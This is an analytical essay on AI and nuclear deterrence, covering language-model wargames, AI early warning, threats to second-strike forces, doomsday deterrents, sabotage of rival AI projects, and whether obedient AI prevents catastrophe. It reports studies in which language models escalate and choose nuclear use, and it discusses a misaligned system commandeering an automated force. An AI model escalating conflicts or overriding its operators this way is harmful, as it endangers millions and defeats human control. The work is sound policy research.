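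The sources are anonymous, and boarding a ship is far less serious than a nuclear exchange, so Biddle's suggestion that the incident could have led to human extinction is a stretch. It is also unclear how much the model contributed to the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the cyber war games, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that there have always been bad intelligence officers who do not ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source. The analyst, the commanders and the pilots were all people, and for a while none of them stopped the operation.

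Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher, think that even accurate AI could contribute to a nuclear war. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that existing systems can amplify ordinary human weaknesses by giving leaders too much information to absorb, too quickly. One such weakness is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep up with the number of victims.

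Slovic and Lin illustrate this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and save American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. That share fell only slightly, to 27.6%, when the strike would kill 2 million.

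Later the respondents saw both strikes together. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but support for carrying out one of the two strikes rose to 40%, mostly because the smaller one now looked moderate. This matters for any system that gives a president several options, since an extreme option could make a terrible one more attractive even if every casualty estimate is correct.

The experiment did not involve AI, and the respondents were members of the public considering a first strike, not leaders responding to a warning. A staff officer could produce the same effect using a sheet of paper. The experiment therefore supports the claim about human judgement better than the claim that AI makes that judgement worse. Slovic and Lin's argument for the claim about AI is mostly about speed and volume. That argument is plausible but has been tested much less.

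### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each leading a nuclear superpower. Every turn, both models announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

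GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but when it faced defeat by a set deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a rule meant to simulate accidents raised it to all-out war. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objected that these accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Real breakdowns can also stop an attack, for instance when an order fails to get through.

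Newspapers emphasized the 95% figure. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. A New York Post headline about "bloodthirsty" models nevertheless claimed that they are, and AI Frontiers calls the headline accurate.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, had calmer results. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

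Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the games' design, since Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent that also escalated.

The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

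The language an AI model is working in can affect whether it launches a nuclear weapon. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a board game in which one side could launch a nuclear weapon without risk of retaliation. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of trials in English and 17% in Japanese. Several other models launched nearly every time, regardless of language.

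These results are weak evidence about what states would do. A result that changes with the language of the question can hardly show how governments behave. The models had no country to lose, and no generals, allies or voters to answer to. Payne, who calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The models were also trained on a lot of Cold War strategy. When a model reasons about credibility as Schelling did, it may be repeating his argument, which would not be independent evidence that he was right.

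The simulations are better evidence about the advice a government might get from such a model. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation. But Jensen and colleagues asked only single questions and did not test whether a model's answer would change a human decision.

### Whether AI could make warnings safer

AI might also have helped in 1980. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways it could make false alarms rarer. Software can use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, and in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing such a program for the US Space Force. Software can also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or spot odd readings from a failing sensor. A program that compared the warning screens with the raw satellite and radar data could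 have flagged the faulty chip within seconds.

The benefit could be large. In the example above, cutting false alarms from one day in 100,000 to one in a million would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to 50%. Leaders might also gain time. If a president has ten minutes and analysts need four to check a warning, software that did the same check in one minute would give him three more minutes to think. That is a lot of time if he would otherwise have to decide before radar could confirm the warning.

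These gains depend on the software working in a crisis, when it would matter most. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists the difference between peacetime and crisis data among the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Agahi adds that a system may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether one is a threat, the kind of judgement Petrov made.

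Better warning could also lead governments to adopt riskier launch plans, which would cancel the benefit. Odom opposed launching on warning in 1979 because the warnings were not good enough. If AI made them good enough, or made leaders believe they were, his objection would be much weaker, and a government might plan to launch before any warhead had landed. It would have fewer false alarms, but each one would be more likely to start a nuclear war.

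## Whether advanced AI would push states towards new doomsday deterrents

Missiles on submarines and trucks deter an attacker who cannot find them all. If AI could find them, a nuclear state might lose its second strike, and its government would have to decide what to threaten instead. Some writers fear that it would choose something closer to Kahn's doomsday machine than anything the superpowers built. The sequence they have in mind goes roughly like this:

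1. AI helps a leading state find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, and shoot down whatever survives a first strike.
2. The rival's ability to retaliate weakens.
3. The rival looks for a threat that nobody can disarm.
4. It accepts one that is harder to control and would harm countries outside the dispute.

In the condition *q* × *D* > *G*, AI would lower *q*, the chance of retaliation, and the rival would compensate by making its threat more certain or more destructive. Pimpale's 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* sets out most of this sequence. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) raises a similar worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. All of this is forecasting, since AI has not yet deprived any state of its second-strike capability.

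### Finding every weapon at once

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI will soon disarm a major nuclear power. They went through the problem weapon by weapon in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies search mainly by sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors that pick up steel hulls, satellite images of faint wakes and reports from underwater drones. But the attacker would need enormous numbers of sensors, some in waters its enemy patrols. The enemy could jam them, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. For parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because they had to pass through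 narrow waters near Iceland, but never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

An attacker also has very little room for error, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. Its chance of sinking all ten is 0.95 to the 10th power, or about 60%. At 99% each, the chance is about 90%. If the attacker must also destroy 100 mobile launchers, again with a 99% chance for each, its chance of complete success falls to about a third. The failures would probably not be independent, since one flaw in the tracking system could hide many submarines at once. This would make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than in these calculations.

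Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding a vehicle in a huge set of images. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training the AI. But a state can protect its launchers cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster, and none of this requires advanced AI.

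Missile defence has the least promising record. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If Washington fired each at a different warhead, they would stop about 24. Attackers can also add decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but would not stop Russia's.

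It is harder to assess whether AI could help an attacker cut the enemy's communications. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and AI cannot do much to help an attacker reach them. A cyberattack seems more promising, but the attacker could not test it on the real network without appearing to start a war. Even if it worked, a British submarine commander could still open the letter of last resort, which contains the prime minister's instructions on whether to retaliate.

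Pimpale thinks all this would be much easier if the attack came without warning. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines at sea. The attacker would have to find those few submarines, destroy almost everything else within about ten minutes, and intercept perhaps a few dozen missiles that escaped. AI would contribute mostly by making military hardware cheap, including some 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale sets the scenario in the mid-2030s and estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare.

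The software might be ready sooner than that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. But the pace would depend on factories and rockets, and Pimpale admits it is uncertain whether AI would cut their costs enough. Disguising 100,000 interceptors would also be very hard. A rival that saw them going up could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, leaving the attacker with the harder problem that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe.

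A lead in AI may also be too small or too brief to use. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that no single advance would let one state dominate another. A state might need to be many steps ahead, which is difficult while well-resourced spies can steal AI models.

We can infer little about superintelligence from this. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work even against a superintelligence. They also cite Deudney and Singh, who think such a system would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. If so, humans guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon's view is the better guide to the next few years because it rests on physical limits already understood, but nobody has good grounds for confidence either way about the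 longer term.

### Fear without a disarming strike

A government might act long before it lost the ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to launch in a crisis. In the 1950s, fear of an imaginary "missile gap" similarly pushed the United States to build more missiles.

AI could make mistakes like this more common because some improvements would be invisible. Other countries would notice a new network of underwater sensors, which takes years to build, but Russia and China might never know if the United States became much better at analysing images it already had. They might also suspect a breakthrough that had not happened. Winter-Levy thinks the most dangerous periods will come when AI improves faster than other states can adapt.

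A leading state might not use such an advantage. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons while relying on a system that nobody could test in advance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own.

However, a rival may find this history less comforting than Americans do. Winter-Levy describes "damage limitation" as a long-standing American policy. Its supporters think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so they would value being able to destroy 90% of an enemy's arsenal. A rival that knows this has reason to worry well before AI can find all its weapons.

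Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore expect second-strike capabilities to survive, but they are not reassured. Worried states would build more warheads and hide them in riskier ways. Launchers crash more often when they drive faster, and submarines that avoid radio contact are harder to call back. Some governments might also let lower-ranking officers order a launch.

### What a lagging state could do

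A state with weaker AI would have several ways to protect its deterrent, most of them less extreme than a doomsday weapon. The table draws on Pimpale, Goldstein and Salib, and the 80,000 Hours interview.

| Response | Attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More missiles, submarines and decoys | Familiar technology that needs no lead in AI | The leading state's costs may fall faster |
| Delegated launch authority | Cheap, and protects against a decapitation strike | More people could start a war by mistake |
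| A treaty with the leading state | Avoids the cost of an arms race | The leading state would want large concessions and might later break its word |
| Sabotage of the leading state's AI | Attacks the source of its advantage | Works only early, and could itself start a war |
| A doomsday weapon | Missile defences cannot stop it | Harms its owner and countries outside the dispute |

The treaty's terms would be harsh for the weaker state. Pimpale expects the leading state to demand terms that reflect the power it expects to have in a few years, since it could wait and ask for more then. It might demand minerals, access to markets or a much larger share of the resources in space. To make its promises believable, the leading state could place some of its military technology in escrow, to be released to the weaker state if the leading state cheated. Pimpale thinks the weaker state should accept,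 because later offers would be worse.

Governments sometimes refuse humiliating terms even when the alternative is worse. A government that refused, and could no longer afford to match its rival's spending, would have the strongest reason to consider a doomsday weapon.

### Doomsday weapons as a last resort

Pimpale names nuclear bombs designed to spread extra fallout and biological weapons as two kinds of doomsday weapon that a state without advanced AI might be able to build, and calls them "last-ditch efforts". Neither would have to be delivered by missile, so even the best missile defence would not stop them.

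A state could set off fallout bombs on its own territory, but they would kill far more people at home than in the leading state. Pimpale doubts that they would end the world, because most fallout lands near the explosion and governments elsewhere could shelter people and control what they ate. Pimpale guesses that deaths in the leading state could range from tens of thousands to millions, depending on the number of bombs and the quality of the precautions. Millions of deaths might well be enough to deter that state.

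Pimpale also mentions a possible toll in the billions, mostly in countries outside the dispute, but offers no calculation. The figure does not fit well with those doubts about fallout. A contagious disease seems more likely to cause a toll that high.

For the state that built it, a weapon of this kind would have serious disadvantages:

- **Politics.** Other countries would have "everything to lose" and nothing to gain, so they might impose sanctions, which would also hold back the owner's other military work. People living near the bombs would object too, although Pimpale expects China to find it easier than the United States to suppress them.
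- **Preparation by the enemy.** The owner has to announce the weapon for it to deter anyone, and the leading state can then store food and build shelters. Pimpale calls such weapons a "wasting asset", because their owner must keep making them worse to get the same effect.
- **Vulnerability.** Fallout bombs would probably sit at fixed sites, and an attacker might destroy them before they went off.
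- **Accidents.** A disease could escape from the laboratory while the military was hurrying to finish the weapon.

Credibility may be the biggest problem. A threat to poison one's own country sounds like a bluff, as Pimpale acknowledges, so the weapon could raise *D* while lowering *q*. A state that made a biological threat would also be admitting that it had breached the 1972 convention, as the Soviet Union would have been.

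Goldstein and Salib imagine a variation in which a weaker state hides a stockpile of nuclear weapons somewhere remote and threatens to detonate it there. They suggest that enough explosions might cause nuclear winter. But the soot in nuclear winter comes mainly from burning cities, and explosions in a remote place would burn very little. The threat might frighten a government that had not studied the subject, but it would not be a reliable substitute for a second strike.

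It is also unclear how often a state would need anything so drastic. Goldstein and Salib themselves point out that nuclear threats protect a country's survival much better than its lesser interests. A state with superior AI might win one proxy war after another, and its rival could not plausibly threaten to end the world over each of them. Where survival is at stake, even a modest arsenal is a strong deterrent. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and still cannot force it to give way on matters it really cares about.

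A frightened government would probably start with decoys, extra warheads and delegated launch authority. A small nuclear power with few or no submarines would have the strongest case for a doomsday weapon, because it has the fewest weapons to hide and the least money to spend on hiding them.

### Russia's answer to missile defence

Russia already has weapons that it presents as an answer to American missile defence. In March 2018 President Putin announced several of them, including Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile; Avangard, a hypersonic glider that can change course in flight; Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. He said Russia was responding to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited missile defences. In October 2025 he announced successful tests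 of Burevestnik and Poseidon.

Russia's stated motive fits the feared pattern well. It worried that its missiles might not get through and looked for weapons that nobody could intercept. According to Pimpale, the Soviet Union reacted in much the same way to American missile defence plans in the 1980s, adding warheads and looking for ways around the defences.

The rest of the pattern fits less well. Russia was not losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, since 44 interceptors could not stop an arsenal of about 4,400 usable warheads. AI also had little to do with the programme. Sarmat and Avangard are new ways of delivering ordinary nuclear warheads, and Moscow can withhold them as it can any other missile. National prestige and the hope of a better bargaining position may explain some of the programme, as they do for many weapons.

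Poseidon comes closest to a doomsday weapon. Russian state media have suggested arming it with a bomb designed to spread fallout. Pimpale thinks even this would be too weak to count, because the drone would still have to get close to its target. The nuclear engines are also dangerous in peacetime. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian test site killed at least five specialists, and American officials concluded it happened during an attempt to recover a Burevestnik.

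Russia's example is fairly good evidence that a nuclear power will react to a defence decades before it works. It is much weaker evidence that the reaction will lead to a doomsday weapon, because Russia had thousands of warheads and did not need one.

### Threats that carry themselves out

AI might also strengthen a deterrent without any new kind of bomb, by making it more certain that a state would carry out its threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, discusses using AI to make commitments, in which an actor binds itself so that backing out is impossible or would leave it much worse off. The survey suggests that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more common by letting actors attach credible threats to complicated demands.

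Kahn's "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would have had to judge whether Soviet actions broke a criminal code written for the Soviet Union. A computer in 1960 could at best count nuclear explosions, and could not have distinguished a blockade from a naval exercise. An AI system might be able to do so, which means a government could automate threats over much lesser offences than a nuclear attack. The system would also make mistakes in identifying these offences, and the other side might not know in advance how it would classify an unclear case.

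Hammond and colleagues add that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to remove people from the decision. They also warn of a "commitment race", in which several actors make commitments that cannot all be kept, like the conflicting codes of Kahn's two machines.

The case study "Dead Hands and Automated Deterrence" gives two examples. The first is Perimeter, which it describes as automated and almost impossible to override once triggered. This example is weaker than it looks, because the evidence suggests that officers in a bunker had to make the final decision. The second is an American air defence system that shot down a British aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. This is better evidence of what can go wrong, even when people can override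 an automated system.

Goldstein and Salib suggest a different design, in which an arsenal launches automatically unless its owner sends a coded stop signal at regular intervals. Such a system would not have to recognise an attack, so a faulty satellite could not set it off, but a failed stop signal could. Suppose each signal has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. An owner who sends one every hour would send 87,600 in ten years, with about an 8% chance of an unwanted launch. Sending one every ten minutes would raise that chance to about 41%.

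The owner could wait for several missed signals before launching, which would make accidents much rarer but give an attacker more time to destroy the weapons. A state that feared losing its missiles within ten minutes could not wait long, so the states most likely to want the system would also face the greatest risk of an accidental launch. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, though this is speculation about motives.

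### Forces that fight on without their leaders

Autonomous forces that kept fighting after an attack destroyed their government are even more speculative. They might be drones, or software that attacks an enemy's power grid and communications. If a state announced that it had them, an attacker would know that killing the leadership would not end the war.

AI may not be dependable enough for a doomsday deterrent. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) considers the objection that autonomous cyber weapons would be too fragile to run without supervision, because AI models mishandle unusual situations and an enemy would deliberately create some. It argues that software agents have an easier task than drones, because network traffic follows fixed rules and carries labels, so an agent does not have to interpret blurred images.

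That answer deals only with perception. A force acting on its own would also have to judge whether its government was gone and whether the enemy had given up. A missile strike is over within hours, but a leaderless force might go on attacking for months with nobody able to accept a surrender. Such a force would be a doomsday capability only if it could destroy enough. Software that shut down food and power supplies across a continent might do that, but a few thousand drones guarding a border could not.

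### Threatening the AI project instead

A state could also try to stop its rival from getting dangerous AI. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes the targets as data centres and the energy supplies that AI training needs.

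In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe a deterrence plan whose main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. Other states would respond with milder sabotage first and more severe sabotage if the project continued. They would also keep talking to the rival about what they would not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and because security at most AI companies is lax.

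MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it does not depend on revenge. Carrying out the threat stops the rival's AI project, whereas nuclear retaliation cannot undo the attack that prompted it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The mildest failure would be the loss of a data centre. If MAIM works, nobody gets the AI that would reveal a rival's submarines, so states have less reason to want a doomsday weapon.

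An early critique was *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when only months separated them, and whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one, and that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI companies and prepare attacks on them.

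Preparing an attack is much easier than deciding to carry it out. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think leaders might take the risk if a recursion were clearly under way, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba. But it could be too late by then. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that according to most projections it would take months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they had inspectors in place.

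Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised the problem that seems hardest to answer, which is that a threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its project. By halting, the state would lose about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged the project. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the state, and failure through sabotage would cost it 10 in wasted money. It should go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 100/110, or about 91%. A nuclear threat can deter at a much lower probability because the punishment is much larger than what the state could gain.

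Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also don't believe that a state expecting such a strong response would race regardless of the consequences. Their argument that MAIM can be useful without deterring is convincing, but sabotage would then be a way of delaying a project, and a state might have to repeat it for years.

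Each attack would carry a risk of nuclear war. Pimpale notes that many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and that warning systems cannot detect whether an approaching missile has a nuclear warhead. An attack on a data centre could therefore look like a decapitation strike. Moving data centres to remote places would reduce the risk, as would using cyberattacks instead of missiles.

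Rehman's group and another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, also worry that states would strike too early because they could not see what their rivals were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Their argument is largely fair, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate self-defence could also make governments more willing to use it on poor evidence.

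Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would probably not replace nuclear deterrence. A state that sabotages a superpower's most valuable project has to be able to survive the response, and for most states that requires the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a state waited until that ability was in doubt, it would have the strongest incentive to sabotage the project just when doing so was most dangerous.

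### Agreements to halt

Other researchers want governments to stop the race by agreement. Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He said members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the ban.

So a halt might also rely on force, but Yudkowsky would have states agree on a rule first and then enforce it together. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start by threatening each other, and hope the threats will persuade them to accept inspections and eventually a treaty. Both approaches assume that outsiders can detect dangerous progress in time to stop it.

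Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask why two states would agree to hold back from racing. They start with illustrative payoffs in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and the one left behind gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. To allow for the dangers of a race, they then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice for each state.

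They argue that this reasoning fails because a state's choice affects its rival's. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the rival has an 80% chance of holding back if the first state does, but a 20% chance if the first state races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average (0.8 × 3), while racing is worth 1.6 (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1). The conclusion depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Rendall and colleagues see some room for such restraint, since they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

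Pimpale is less hopeful about a treaty limited to AI. The leading state would give up its advantage by signing, so it has little military reason to do so unless sabotage is already doing it great harm. Verification would also be difficult, because inspectors can measure computing power more easily than what a model can do. But public pressure over other harms from AI might push governments into an agreement that their generals would not have chosen.

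Even a successful halt would leave existing AI in use. Software that searches satellite pictures for missile launchers does not have to be superintelligent, and armed forces could keep improving it with more data and better sensors. To keep their second strikes safe, states would still have to hide their weapons well, and might need separate limits on missile defences.

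## Whether AI that obeys its operators would prevent such a catastrophe

Suppose a government that fears a decapitation strike puts an AI system in charge of its nuclear deterrent. The AI has no aims of its own, hides nothing and follows its instructions exactly. It must launch if it is at least 95% sure that the country is under nuclear attack or that an enemy missile has hit the capital, unless a leader cancels the launch within ten minutes. It must also raise the readiness of the country's forces whenever the rival raises its own.

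This government would have avoided the problem that worries MIRI most, its own AI turning against it. But the government could still start a nuclear war it did not want, in at least four ways.

### Four ways an obedient deterrent could fail

The sensors could supply false data, as American warning computers did in 1979 and 1980. A launch caused by a faulty chip would be an accident, and one caused by hacked sensors would be misuse by the hacker. But the AI could also launch wrongly when everything was working as designed. Even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, one in twenty of the attacks it rates as 95% likely will not be real, and its instructions are to launch in all twenty cases. The cause of such a launch would be structural, because the government accepted that error rate when it chose the threshold, perhaps because it might have lost its missiles while waiting for more certainty.

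The chance to cancel helps only if the leaders can tell the alarm is false. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Stanislav Petrov had a single alarm to assess in 1983 and time to doubt it. With a modern AI system, he might have faced dozens of high-confidence alerts at once, each requiring a response. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, similarly warns of unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control".

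A panicking leader could also give a bad order. A president woken at three in the morning during a crisis might lower the launch threshold from 95% to 60%. The AI would comply at once, and up to two in five of its launches would then be mistakes. This would be misuse by Martin's definition, even though the president meant no harm. A general given the same order might stall until the president calmed down.

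Better sensors would not help if the rival crossed the line by mistake. In a conventional war, a rival's missile aimed at an air base might go off course and hit the capital. The AI would correctly detect the hit and launch. The accident would become a nuclear war because the instructions made no allowance for accidents. If the government left out such an exception because it feared the rival would exploit it, the deeper cause is structural.

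Martin tells a story that combines several of these failures. During a military exercise, a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions and raises a false alarm, and NATO responds by striking first. Martin classifies the story as misuse even though it begins with a malfunction, so these labels are only a rough guide.

Finally, two obedient systems could provoke each other. Suppose one state's AI answers every rise in the rival's readiness with a rise 0.9 times as large, and the rival's AI answers with one 1.3 times as large. Engineers who tested the first system alone would find that it dampens escalation. But when the two systems interact, each full round multiplies the rise by 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17, so after ten rounds it is nearly five times its original size. Each AI may then interpret the other side's preparations as the start of an attack.

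Hammond and colleagues compare such feedback loops to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms worsened the crash but did not cause it, and a temporary halt in trading helped contain it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for other critical AI systems. But two hostile states would have to agree on a pause, and a state that expects to lose its missiles within ten minutes would not want one. This is a structural risk, and making either AI more obedient would not reduce it, because neither system malfunctions and nobody gives a foolish order.

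### An AI that understood what its operators wanted

People who put alignment first can object that the AI in this example is obedient but poorly aligned. Its operators wanted to be safe, but it followed the literal wording of a rule they had written in peacetime. An AI that understood what they wanted would have warned them against building the device. If put in charge of it anyway, it would doubt a weak alarm, ask the president whether he really meant to lower the threshold, and help both governments negotiate a way out.

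This is a good reply to the cases of the panicked order and the stray missile, because hardly any government wants a nuclear war over a guidance failure. It also has some support from Hammond and colleagues, who think a sufficiently robust AI might escalate less than people do, because it could absorb a lot of information quickly, consider many outcomes and judge how uncertain it was.

The warning against building the device is less dependable. The first American war plan frightened President Eisenhower, and he approved it anyway. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines an obedient AI carefully explaining to its operators how dangerous it would be to let such systems spread. It concludes that the operators might or might not be persuaded.

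The AI might not even give the warning. In the earlier invented example, a doomsday device made its owner safer but greatly increased expected deaths worldwide. If the government asked only how to ensure the country's survival, an AI that served it faithfully would recommend building the device. The AI would advise against it only if its operators cared about foreigners, or if the AI cared about them even though its operators did not. As Hammond and colleagues put it, aligning AI systems with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

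AI might do more good as a negotiator. Hammond and colleagues name uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make believable promises as two widely recognised causes of costly conflict. AI could in theory reduce both. A rival could read an AI's code or run it on test cases to predict its behaviour, which is impossible with a human leader. But these methods have no practical uses yet, and governments are unlikely to show rivals the code that controls their missiles.

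Some evidence also suggests that language models cooperate poorly, though it dates from 2024 and today's models are far more capable. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

### A deterrent with doubts

Credibility is a harder problem for the reply, because a deterrent that hesitates deters less. How much less depends on why the AI hesitates.

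If the AI merely doubts the facts, the loss of deterrence may be tolerable. In the earlier example, the rival is deterred as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation, *q*, is above 0.1. Suppose the AI refuses to launch on warning and waits until nuclear explosions confirm the attack. If a surprise attack would destroy its missiles half the time while it waited, the chance of retaliation would still be 0.5, five times the threshold. The rival might try to make an attack ambiguous, for instance by sabotaging command posts one at a time, but that would be a considerable gamble.

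Doubts about whether to retaliate at all are much more damaging. Like Kavka's nation N, a decent government may threaten retaliation without wanting anyone to carry it out. An AI that acted on this deeper wish would not retaliate. A rival who understood the AI would expect this, so *q* would fall towards zero, and the AI would bring back the doubt that automation is supposed to remove.

A government could build an AI that is sceptical about alarms but unconditionally committed to retaliation. This would be much safer than the original design, and it is close to what Perimeter's builders said they wanted. But the government would have to order the AI to ignore the government's own deeper wishes on the decision that matters most. States whose missiles or leaders would not survive if they waited for explosions would also be unwilling to accept an AI that is sceptical about alarms.

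### What soldiers' judgement adds

Soldiers can resist a bad order, a safeguard that an obedient AI lacks. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an army as a network in which each level turns a broad order, such as taking an island, into smaller orders for the level below. This works only if people obey, but soldiers keep a little room for judgement. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal, so a bad order from the top doesn't automatically spread through the whole force.

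Petrov used this kind of judgement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he did not report the alarm up the chain of command. Keating suggests that people who call for a human in the loop have someone like him in mind. An AI that obeyed instructions to report every alarm would have reported this one.

Torges expects automation to remove this safeguard from the bottom of the network upwards. The US Air Force is already developing drones to replace human wingmen, who could hesitate. The crew of one aircraft directs a handful of these drones and flies with them. Next, a lead drone might receive an order to suppress the air defences in an area and work out the details for the rest of the swarm. In the extreme case, one person commands a network of machines that will carry out any order. A single hacker, coup plotter or misaligned system could then use most of the force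 for its own ends, and perfect alignment would prevent only the threat from a misaligned system.

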